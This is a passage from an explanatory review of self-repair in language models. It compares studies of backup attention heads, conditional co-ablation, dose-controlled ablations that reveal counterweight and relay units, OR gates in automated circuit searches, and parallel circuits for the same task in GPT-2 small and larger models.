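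In the 1B model, one response hid another. When everything was free to respond, the two suppressing heads contributed almost nothing to the repair. Holding the single main backup head fixed increased the drop by only 0.10, but holding the suppressing heads fixed as well increased it by another 0.94. This is probably because the backup head normally restores the prediction of the right name, so the suppression continues, and when the backup head can't respond, the suppression lifts instead. A test that blocked only one of these responses could miss most of the compensation.

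The smaller models compensated more partly because they had more suppression to lift. Before any damage, the two suppressing heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model. A similar trend appeared in OPT, another family of language models, but size is unlikely to be the only factor. The Chinchilla model studied by McGrath and colleagues, which is about as large as the 6.9B Pythia model, restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers on factual prompts. However, the two experiments used different tasks and removed different parts. The Pythia experiment also used only one trained model of each size, so some of the variation could come from chance differences between training runs.

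Models also compensate for heads that are damaged but not removed. In the 410M model, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten name-copying heads to 4-bit numbers, with settings chosen to make the rounding unusually harmful. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. When they instead removed a random half of nearly all the heads in a model, repair averaged around zero. Such widespread damage can remove the backups along with the heads they would replace.

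If the name-copying heads of the 410M model lose 0.8 logits, the output barely changes. In the 12B model, about two-thirds of a similar loss reaches the output. Damage to the circuit would therefore predict the full model's behaviour better in the 12B model than in the 410M model, at least on this task.

### What a single removal can miss

Removing components one at a time tends to underrate backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this effect for the eight backup name movers. When it scored heads by ablating each one individually, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time. That figure was 94% when it scored heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed.

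Redundancy can also occur within a single attention head. A head assigns each earlier token a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens that have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If a researcher removes the score of either of the first two tokens, all the weight moves to the other one and the output stays the same. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

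The same problem affects methods that estimate importance from slopes without removing anything. In this example, slightly increasing the first score shifts weight from the second token to the first. Both tokens have the same value, so the output doesn't change, and its slope with respect to either score is zero. Edin and colleagues found this kind of compensation in all the language models they tested. They changed the slope calculation to approximate the effect of removing several scores together, which improved the circuits that an automated search found.

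Small groups of components can have substitutes too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Removing the five clearest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit models got from repetition, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a community of 443 heads that included those five destroyed 97.1%. The community was so large that no equally large set of mostly different heads existed in the same layers for comparison.

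This result revises Rushing and Nanda's informal impression that induction heads are not self-repaired, but it doesn't establish that other heads take over. Many heads may already share the work, so losing five could make little difference even if the others don't change.

Rushing and Nanda argue that repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits because it is imperfect. A few components usually matter much more than the rest, so a component that seems half as important as it is will often still be found. This is a reasonable defence of removing components one at a time to find the primary ones. The argument is weaker for borderline components, and it hardly applies to backups that contribute little until something else fails.

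The measured compensation also depends on the replacement value. Zero ablation can push the residual stream far outside its normal range. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct contribution to that logit was positive, and only normalisation could have caused the increase. Mean and resample ablation usually disturb the stream less, but their results depend on which other inputs the researcher chooses. The 5% drop on IOI, the 70% restoration in Chinchilla and the averages for single heads come from different replacements, models and tasks, so they are not measurements of the same quantity.

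Measuring compensation at the output also makes late components easier to find than early ones. A head can affect the next-token logits directly only if it writes to the final token's residual stream. Many early heads write elsewhere and influence the answer through later heads. Suppose removing one such head, which has no direct effect, would lower the logit by 1 if nothing compensated. If another early head restores 0.9, the logit falls by 0.1. The change in logit minus the change in direct effect is then −0.1, so the standard measure would show slight breakage even though 90% of the loss was repaired.

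*Every Ablation Is a Dose* raises the related objection that reading a component's contribution straight from its output becomes less accurate the further the component is from the end of the network. The paper gives this as the reason earlier studies found compensation only in late layers. To find an early backup, researchers could measure what the later heads receive. For example, they could remove an early head in the IOI circuit that detects the repeated name, then check whether the name movers still attend to the correct name. If they do, removing other early heads as well would help identify which ones had preserved the information.

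## Removing a whole circuit and looking for a replacement

Removing only a backup may change nothing, because the primary component still works. Researchers therefore look for backups by removing the known circuit, or the main part of it, and testing what remains.

### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Suppose a model is an OR gate that outputs 1 if either a primary component P or a backup B is working. A third component, N, has no connection to the output.

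| P | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| working | working | 1 |
| working | removed | 1 |
| removed | working | 1 |
| removed | removed | 0 |

Removing P, B or N alone leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who removed one component at a time would find all three equally unimportant. Once P is gone, removing B changes the output to 0, while removing N still has no effect.

Measuring slopes doesn't help. The gate can be written as

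output = p + (1 − p)b

where p and b are 1 for a working component and 0 for a removed one. The slope with respect to b is 1 − p, which is 0 while P works.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* formalizes this argument. It proves that two components of an intact model, b and n, can have the same activation, the same slope of the output with respect to each, and the same effect when removed alone. Once a primary set S is removed, however, removing b changes the output and removing n does not. No score based only on those three properties can therefore distinguish b from n. The proof uses the gate above, with its output added to the model's logits.

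The proof shows that such a model can exist, and it covers only information about each component separately. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are easier to find. In the intact model, they put an average of 19% of their attention on the right name, compared with 3% for other heads. Ranking heads by this attention alone places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 96% of the time. But this ranking works only for someone who already knows what a name-copying head looks like.

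### Comparing importance before and after a removal

Conditional co-ablation, the method that gives the paper its title, needs no such knowledge, but the researcher has to supply the primary set S. For each remaining component u, the method measures how much removing u changes the logits z, first with S present and then with S removed:

δ(u) = z(nothing removed) − z(u removed)

δ(u | S) = z(S removed) − z(S and u removed)

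score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

E measures the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes across all possible next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over the prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount counts as no change because it leaves the probabilities the same. In the OR gate, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 when P is removed, while N's stays at 0, so the score distinguishes B from N.

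This growth comes from an interaction between components. For two components p and u, the interaction is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

I(p, u) = δ(p and u) − δ(p) − δ(u)

Since δ(u | p) = δ(p and u) − δ(p), it follows that

δ(u | p) = δ(u) + I(p, u)

Removing p changes the effect of u by exactly their interaction. In the OR gate, the separate effects are both 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is 1. If S contains several components, the change also includes u's interactions with every combination of them, and the method measures the total without calculating each interaction. For three primary heads and 141 candidates, this takes 283 runs over the prompts. Pairing every candidate with every primary head would take 567 runs and still would not measure interactions among three or more heads.

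The score treats suppression differently from the older studies that add up changes in direct effects. Suppose removing a suppressing head raises the answer's score by 1 while the primary heads work, but by only 0.4 once they are gone. The older studies would count the difference as 0.6 of compensation. Here, the head's score is negative because its effect has shrunk (0.4² − 1² = −0.84 if size is measured by the square), so it ranks at the bottom.

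A component can score high without having changed its behavior. If two components each contribute 1 to a total capped at 1, removing either one makes the other essential, even though the remaining component's output stays the same. To establish that a component is a backup in the strict sense, researchers also have to measure its contribution.

### The backups in the IOI circuit

The main experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* took the three name movers in GPT-2 small as the primary set. Their direct contribution to the logit difference was 2.52, but removing them lowered the difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

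The other 133 heads changed by slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the eight backups supplied only about half of the heads' compensation. The two suppressing heads are among the 133, so some of that change is probably due to weaker suppression.

The drop of 0.28 is 11% of the original difference, whereas Wang and colleagues reported a drop of 5% when they found the backups. They used mean ablation and 15 sentence templates, with an average difference of 3.56. The later experiment used one template and zero ablation, which also removes the information that the output is a name. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the gap.

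Removing the primaries and the backups together shows how much single removals understate their importance:

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops when removed singly | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The drop from removing all eleven heads together is 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each one separately. For a random set of the same size, the joint drop is about equal to the sum. Without the eleven heads, the logit difference is still 1.27, and the model picks the right name in 71% of sentences. There may be further backups, or other parts of the model may already have been contributing to the right answer before the heads were removed.

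The researchers tested whether their score could identify the eight backups without labels marking which heads they were. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head, where 0.5 is chance. The new score reached 0.941. Among standard scores that estimate each head's importance in the intact model, the best reached 0.665, and ranking heads only by their effect after the removal reached 0.758. But another measurement of the intact model, how strongly the size of a head's outputs correlates with the size of the name movers' outputs, reached 0.93.

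To test whether any damage of this size would produce a similar ranking, the researchers removed other sets of three heads instead. From 5,000 random sets, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal damaged the task, and in how much it changed the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Rescaling by the normalisation steps doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers held the divisors at their values from the intact network, the AUC rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80% of their growth.

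The choice of primary set affects the result, but the set doesn't have to be complete. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the AUC to 0.74.

A ranking can have a high AUC and still contain many errors near the top. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six were in the top 20. Some of the apparent errors may be real backups, because Wang and colleagues chose their eight by an arbitrary threshold. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents evidence that two more heads, 1 and 6 in layer 11, are backups.

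The top eight heads did contribute to the repair. After removing the name movers, the researchers fixed these heads' outputs at their values from the intact model, so the heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they fixed the documented backups and 0.27 when they fixed random heads.

### Completing the circuit

A circuit that lacks its backups should lose more than the full model does when its primary heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures incompleteness as the gap between these two losses. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight top-scoring heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads raised it slightly, to 0.50.

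The documented backups reduced the gap only to 0.30, so the heads chosen by the score did slightly better. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal gave the smallest gap, 0.18, but only one of those heads was a documented backup. So matching the full model's average response to a single removal doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads. The circuit may also respond differently from the full model to other removals. Wang and colleagues found that even their circuit with backups responded very differently to some.

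A second test compared removing the name movers and the eight top-scoring heads with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when the test removed random heads instead of the top-scoring ones. The 0.99 gap is large relative to the original logit difference of 2.57 and not much smaller than the random result, though the paper describes it as a close match. The full output probabilities agreed better, with a divergence (0 for identical distributions) of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

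### Other tasks and models

No other task has a documented list of backups to check against, so the researchers measured repair directly. They removed four groups of heads from GPT-2 small, one at a time. After each removal, they held each remaining head in turn at its intact output and recorded the further loss. They used three kinds of prompt for each group, for a total of 12 tests.

The rank correlation between the heads' scores and their measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12, but it averaged only 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It was about 0.2 for the name movers and for induction heads, and close to zero for heads that detect a repeated word. Most heads probably repair nothing, so noise determines their order, which would lower the correlation even if the top of the ranking were accurate. Still, a correlation this low gives little reason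 to trust the score to identify backups in a new task.

The researchers also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on repeated sequences of random tokens. They also call this test circuit completion, but here they removed heads instead of adding them to a circuit. In each model, they removed the four clearest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by the score. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four with ten random heads.

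Random heads are an easy comparison, however, because removing any ten heads that matter for induction would do more damage, whether or not those heads had been dormant. In three of the eight models, removing the ten next-clearest induction heads did more damage than removing the ten chosen by the score. One score calculated from the intact model also did slightly better on average, at 6.86 times the random damage compared with 6.70. The result shows that the method finds useful heads in other models, but it doesn't establish that those heads are backups.

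*The Communication Map of a Transformer* groups attention heads into communities using only the model's weights, so it can identify candidate backups before any heads are removed. For induction heads, it compares the damage from removing the five clearest examples, the rest of their community, and both groups together. If the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect, the paper interprets this as redundancy, although the capped pair described above would also pass this test.

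### OR gates in automated searches

Automated circuit searches tend to miss OR gates for the same reason that single removals do. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a component can combine its inputs. An AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them.

A search can test a connection in two ways. Noising starts from a run on a normal input and replaces the connection's value with one from a corrupted input. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores the normal value.

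| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output lost | No change |
| OR | No change | Output restored |
| ADDER | Output partly lost | Output partly restored |

Most circuit searches use noising. A search that deletes connections one at a time will delete the first input of an OR gate, because the other inputs keep the output unchanged, and keep the last, because the gate then depends on it. The order of the search determines which input is kept. Methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's effect, with all the others intact, miss every input of the gate.

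The smallest faithful circuit therefore includes only one input from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour must instead include every input to each OR gate, but only one input to each AND gate. A circuit chosen for one purpose can be badly suited to the other.

Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search and combine the results. They classify a connection as part of an OR gate if only denoising finds it, an AND gate if only noising does, and an ADDER gate if both do. The two searches have to return circuits of similar size, or the method mislabels many ADDER connections. In GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined circuits missed less of what produces the behaviour. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so a faithfulness score does not show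 what noising alone misses.

In the IOI task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function. For instance, several induction heads fed the same S-inhibition head, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name. These heads act before the name movers, at a stage where measuring direct effects on the output reveals little. The OR gates suggest that the earlier steps of the circuit have redundancy too.

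Denoising would also understate what a dormant backup can do, because it restores the backup's value from the intact model, where the backup was dormant. The eight backup name movers, for example, contributed 0.57 in total while the primaries worked and 1.68 after the primaries were ablated. Conditional co-ablation lets the backups respond, but unlike denoising, it requires a primary set.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a check on an already identified circuit. The researcher removes a component from the circuit running alone, then removes the same component from the full model. If the loss is larger in the circuit, the full model probably contains a substitute that the circuit lacks.

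To test the check on a known case, the researchers trained a small model on a copying task while randomly dropping the output of each of its two attention layers with probability 0.4, always keeping at least one. The model learned the task separately in each layer, so either was enough. Their method for splitting the weights into parts missed many of the redundant parts, and the check revealed this. The toy model also shows that dropping layers during training can create a second route, at least when the training is designed to require one.

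### Searching again after deleting the circuit

A more drastic test is to delete an entire discovered circuit and repeat the search on what is left. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran this test on a task where the verb determines what kind of noun should come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by something inanimate, such as "storm". They scored each model by the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

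Punzo and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and found a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 in each. After they deleted these circuits, the best circuit the same search found had a faithfulness between 0.00003 and 0.0004. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best replacement reached between 0.016 and 0.056. They conclude that the models have no strong, compact backup for the task they tested, but they don't rule out a backup that is spread over many connections or that only a different search would find.

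This is very different from the IOI result and from the argument in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) that circuits with little overlap can do the same task. The backup could be absent, too diffuse for the search to find, or disabled by the test.

The search probably didn't miss a backup. It ranks connections by slopes, which can miss OR gates, but deleting the primary circuit should expose a backup unless several backups can substitute for one another. Punzo and colleagues also corrupted only the top 20 connections, and faithfulness fell to between 0.014 and 0.056. The rest of the model could hardly do the task, so there was little for a search to find. This is also evidence against a backup spread thinly across the model, at least under this kind of deletion.

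This test is harsher than simple deletion, however, because each deleted connection carries its value from the opposite sentence. A faithfulness near 0 therefore means that a model reading "inspected" behaves as if it had read "flooded". If the two sentences' scores are equal and opposite, a model with no preference would have a faithfulness of 0.5. A backup has to outweigh false information to show up in this test, whereas the backup name movers only had to replace missing information.

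The deletion may also cut off the backup's inputs. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP block, which adds little to the answer directly but appears to prepare information about the verb for later components. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the IOI task after losing any single MLP block except the first, so this block probably matters for much more than animacy. If a backup circuit also depends on this block, corrupting the block's input disrupts both circuits, and the test shows no backup even though the second circuit is intact.

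Deleting a large circuit can remove backup pathways along with the primary ones. The deleted circuits contained between 1,342 and 16,806 connections, counting all the links between two components as one, and the search did not exclude backup pathways from them.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives an example of redundancy that such a deletion would hide. It studies how models that take both images and text respond when a picture conflicts with what they have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads that favour the learned answer often changed the model's answer. In 85.5% of those cases, removing any single head would not have changed it. The figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

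Removing a single head weakened the learned answer, so these heads were already contributing to it and none had to become active as a replacement. The model can lose almost any one of them and still give the same answer. But a researcher who deleted all 21 and searched again might find nothing, and could wrongly conclude that the behaviour had no redundancy.

A fairer test for animacy would leave the input to the first MLP block unchanged and remove only later components, by replacing their outputs with averages over both kinds of sentence. This removes the information about the verb without supplying the wrong verb. Researchers could then measure whether any remaining component's effect grows. If the preference vanished and no remaining component's effect grew, these models would most likely have no backup for the removed components.

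## Varying the size of the disturbance

Ablating a primary component gives two measurements of a later component's contribution, one with the primary intact and one without it. If the second is larger, the later component may have switched on when the primary failed, or it may always respond in proportion to the primary's signal, even in the intact model. Distinguishing these cases requires measurements at intermediate levels of damage.

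*Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses such measurements to argue that compensation comes from couplings already active in the intact model, rather than from backup components that switch on after an ablation. This challenges Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism.

### Setting the dose

The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They scored each judgement by its margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

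In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons that reliably supported the right answer on both true and false statements. Giving the core the activation it has on the partner statement removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the margin. In Llama, for example, the combined margin for a true and a false statement fell from 7.78 to 3.67. Swapping every activation in the model would reverse the margin to −7.78, so the core accounts for about a quarter of the full swing.

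Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and their contrast is Δ = a′ − a. For a dose λ, the researchers set the activation to

m − λΔ/2

At λ = +1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0, it has the same value for both statements, so it carries no information about which is true. At λ = −1, it has its partner's value, so its signal is inverted. The researchers also tested λ down to −7, which exaggerates the inverted signal beyond what either statement normally produces.

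### Where ordinary ablations land

Setting the activation to any value v is equivalent to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −1 on the true statement, which inverts the signal, and +1 on the false statement, which changes nothing. If the activations were 10 and 8, the doses would be −9 and +9.

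Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. The dose for a single pair can be much larger, up to 5.1 in absolute size, because the formula divides by the contrast. When the researchers applied mean ablation to two name movers in GPT-2 small, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of sentence pairs with one head and 40% with the other.

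The dose in resample ablation depends on which statement supplies the new value. If that statement belongs to the same class as the original, the dose is near +1 and little changes. If it belongs to the opposite class, the dose is near −1. With equal numbers of each, the average dose is about 0, but the dose in most individual runs is far from 0.

Differences in the size of the disturbance could explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found. But their experiments used general text, where a token has no natural opposite against which to measure that size.

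### Counterweights and relays

The researchers next measured the contributions of later units. Most of these were single MLP neurons, and the others were parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. The researchers held the core at a chosen dose, gave a later unit the activation it has on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin fell. They held the partner's core at the mirrored dose. At λ = 0, both cores therefore had the same value, so any difference left in the later unit's activation had to come from elsewhere in the model.

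Within the range from −1 to +1, the contribution E approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is positive when the unit supports the right answer and negative when it opposes it. "Own" is the unit's contribution without the core's signal, and γ is the effect of that signal on the contribution. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on and contributes less as the signal weakens. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which counteracts the signal, so removing the signal raises the unit's contribution by the size of γ.

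One neuron in Gemma promotes the word "wrong" and has an own value of −0.20 and a γ of −0.65. Its fitted contribution is −0.85 in the intact model, −0.20 without the core's signal and +0.45 when the signal is inverted. It helps in the last case because it still pushes against the core, which now favors the wrong answer, and not because it has taken over the core's job.

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The strongest counterweights also responded in the pretrained versions of the models, so instruction tuning did not create these couplings.

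According to the fitted lines, 33 of the 52 counterweights still oppose the right answer when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0), though less than before. The couplings also vary greatly in size. When the researchers inverted the core's signal in Qwen, the strongest counterweight's contribution rose by about 2.3, while the model's margin fell by 5.2 per statement. In Llama, the strongest counterweight's contribution rose by only 0.06, while the margin fell by 2.1, so even that counterweight made little difference.

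The weights partly indicate which units will respond. The researchers compared the pattern that the core writes to the residual stream with the pattern that each later unit reads. Units with closer alignment tended to have a larger γ, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Alignment could therefore be used to list likely compensators before damaging the model. But it predicts only the order of coupling strengths, not their size or whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. Alignment also correlated about as well with the units' contributions in the intact model as it did with γ.

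All these results come from one task and one answer position. The researchers also chose units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may therefore differ greatly among other units, and the sample would not include a backup that works through less readable patterns.

### How straight the line is

The researchers fitted each line using the doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. At these new doses, the lines accounted for from 65% of the variation in Mistral to 91% in Llama (held-out R²). The typical error was 9% of a unit's range.

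A unit that does switch on could also pass this test. For example, a unit might contribute nothing until the core's signal is gone, then rise steadily to 1 at full inversion. Its contributions at the three fitted doses would be 0, 0 and 1. The straight line that best fits these values misses the unit's contributions at the half doses by only 0.08, and the held-out R² is 0.89.

The fit across all five doses is better evidence against such a switch. Straight lines explained 91% to 98% of the variation in the four models, compared with 78% for the invented unit. Units with large contributions dominate those percentages, so the strongest couplings are probably close to straight, but some weaker ones could still bend sharply. A quadratic curve predicted the half doses better than the line did, so the researchers present the line only as a good approximation.

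The approximation usually fails beyond full inversion (λ = −1), where the response flattens. Only 10 of the 68 coupled units still responded linearly past that point. The law therefore can't predict the size of the response to a zero ablation that lands far outside the normal range.

### Two estimates of the role of normalisation

Contributions can also change without any unit changing its behaviour, because the final normalisation rescales them. The researchers checked one strong counterweight in each of three models and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in its contribution, and at most 0.6% within the normal range of doses. Rescaling can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one, and in half the cases checked it would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change.

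This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%, because the interventions differ. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream. Inverting a signal replaces it with an opposing one, and the largest doses add more than they remove, so the stream can grow. The researchers say their result does not apply to deletion.

The 4.5% and the 30% are also shares of different quantities. In the earlier example, removing a head took 0.5 from a logit of 10, and rescaling the remaining 9.5 by 1.02 restored 0.19. The same rescaling adds only 0.01 to the contribution of a later unit that contributes 0.5. Normalisation can therefore restore much of a loss while accounting for almost none of the change in any one unit.

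### The same test on the IOI circuit

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using a task and a set of heads that others had already studied. They took two of the three name movers as the core and paired each sentence with a copy with the two names swapped. Ten heads from the circuit were in later layers, where the core could influence them.

Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights: the stronger suppressing head, the third name mover and five heads that the paper labels as backups. The suppressing head's γ was −0.89, nearly three times the five backups' total of −0.31, so reduced suppression was again the largest response.

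Two of the three exceptions, heads 1 and 6 in layer 10, are documented backups that hardly responded to the core. The third is the other suppressing head, in layer 11, whose response curved. It seems to receive the core's signal mainly through the stronger suppressing head. When the researchers applied the dose to the stronger head as well, the third head's response became nearly straight, and the R² of the straight-line fit rose from 0.41 to 0.97. This explains the exception, but the response is still curved in the ordinary model, where the stronger head can react freely.

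### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

A component's measured importance can depend on the state of everything around it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence by comparing noising, which corrupts a component in a normal run, with denoising, which restores it in a corrupted run:

interaction = effect of noising − effect of denoising

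Noising one input of an OR gate has no effect, while denoising it restores the output, so the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. The strongest name mover head in GPT-2 small behaves similarly. Restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.29. It ranked first among all heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

For six heads, the researchers moved the activation gradually from its normal value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, much as the contributions of counterweights change with the dose. But interaction and γ are different quantities, and a coupling can produce self-repair without this kind of interaction. For example, if a later unit always subtracts 70% of what the core adds, its γ is negative, yet the interaction is zero because everything after the core is linear.

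Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested how the documented backups responded when they ablated the name movers, and the responses varied. The effect of head 2 in layer 10 grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 2 in layer 11 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). The effects of three other backups changed by at most 0.02. One of these was head 1 in layer 10, which also hardly responded in the dose experiment.

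The same study tested the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit as a group. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also ablated. Without the circuit, the net effect of these heads was to push the model toward the wrong name, so in this test they were not a backup for the circuit as a whole.

### Recruited or already active?

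*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backup name movers as dormant parts that become active when the name movers are removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes the same kind of response as the release of an existing coupling. The papers' measurements agree more closely than these descriptions suggest. The documented backups already contributed 0.57 before the removal, so as a group they were not fully dormant. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backups' response grew as more of the name movers were removed, while the response of matched random heads stayed flat. The paper describes the hand-off as graded, which fits a coupling better than a single switch.

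Suppose a unit contributes 0.6 at λ = 1 and 1.7 at λ = 0. Its own contribution is 1.7, and its γ is 0.6 − 1.7 = −1.1. The negative γ makes it a counterweight, although it supports the right answer at both values of λ. It is also a backup in the usual sense, because it contributes more when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0) than in the intact model (λ = 1). Every counterweight is a backup in this sense, because a negative γ means that its contribution grows when the signal is removed.

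A backup can follow the law even if it is dormant in the intact model. One Mistral neuron has a fitted contribution of 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 without the core's signal. In an OR gate with output p + (1 − p)b, where p is the primary's strength and b is the backup's, removing a working backup (b = 1) lowers the output by 1 − p. The backup's importance therefore rises linearly from 0 to 1 as p falls from 1 to 0. Such a component can be described equally well as a backup or a counterweight.

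There is a factual disagreement about what happens when the core weakens slightly. A coupled unit's contribution changes at once, while a unit with a threshold does nothing until the damage is large enough. Small disturbances to a working model could therefore reveal coupled units but would miss those with thresholds. The straight lines are evidence of coupling in the units tested, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that its results don't rule out threshold backups elsewhere.

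The sign of own matters more than the shape of the response in determining whether a model has a backup. A unit with an own of 1.7 can help the model perform the task without the core, but a unit with an own of −0.2 can't, even if its contribution has risen from −0.85. A study that measures only the rise counts both as compensation.

Like the score in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the contribution E can rise even if the unit's activation stays the same. The researchers leave open whether the units' activations change or later components use those activations differently. A direct response is plausible for many of the strongest couplings because the core's output matches what the units read, but the straight line alone can't establish it.

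## Searching one model for several circuits that do the same task

The experiments so far start from one known circuit and test what happens when part of it is damaged. A researcher can also search an undamaged model for a second circuit that does the same task. Even if the two circuits have few connections in common and each works alone, the evidence from language models so far gives little support for treating each as the other's backup.

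### A search that penalises overlap

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that a language model can have more than one mechanism for the same task. The researchers represented GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,500 connections and used a search that gives each connection an adjustable score, which determines the approximate probability of keeping it. The search changes these scores but not the model's weights. It favours circuits that have few connections, can do the task with everything else set to zero, and stop the rest of the model from doing the task when removed.

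After finding a circuit R, the researchers ran the search again with an added penalty:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(lₑ) over every connection e in R

Here |E| is the number of connections in the whole graph. Reusing a connection from R now adds a penalty, so the search tends to keep one only if it helps enough to outweigh that penalty.

On the IOI task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each picked the right name in every test sentence when run alone. They shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections found in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammar, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. Without the penalty, two IOI searches that differed only in their random seeds found circuits with an overlap of 18.5%.

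The circuits share 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance, since two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The paper, however, describes the 4.1% overlap as close to chance. The circuits share this many connections even though the penalty discourages sharing, so some of the 96 are probably hard to do without.

When measured by components instead of connections, the overlap between the two circuits is 64.2%, so about four-fifths of the components in the first circuit also appear in the second. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect these components. Noise in a shared component's output could therefore disturb both circuits, while cutting a connection might affect only one.

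### Why the second circuit does not take over

The researchers distinguish their circuits from backups. A backup component becomes important only after damage, whereas they describe these circuits as already active in the undamaged model. If the circuits really worked independently and in parallel, the model should survive the loss of either.

Removing the first circuit's connections from the full model lowered its accuracy to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections (93%) remained. Removing the second circuit instead lowered accuracy to 45.8%.

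The 96 missing connections may include some that the second circuit needs. Another possible explanation is interference from the rest of the model. When the second circuit runs alone, zeros replace everything outside it. In the damaged model, its remaining connections run alongside about 30,000 others, which can change what its components compute or add support for the wrong name. Interference kept an intact circuit from taking over in the six-component XOR network described earlier, where other components cancelled its output.

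The search method also partly explains the near-chance accuracy. It favours circuits whose removal disables the task, so it tends to choose connections that any alternative circuit would also need, which makes a takeover less likely.

Researchers could test these explanations by removing only the 1,062 connections that belong to the first circuit but not the second, which would leave the second circuit complete. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the shared connections would explain the original failure. If accuracy stayed near 46%, interference would be the more likely cause.

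### Twenty circuits and the connections they share

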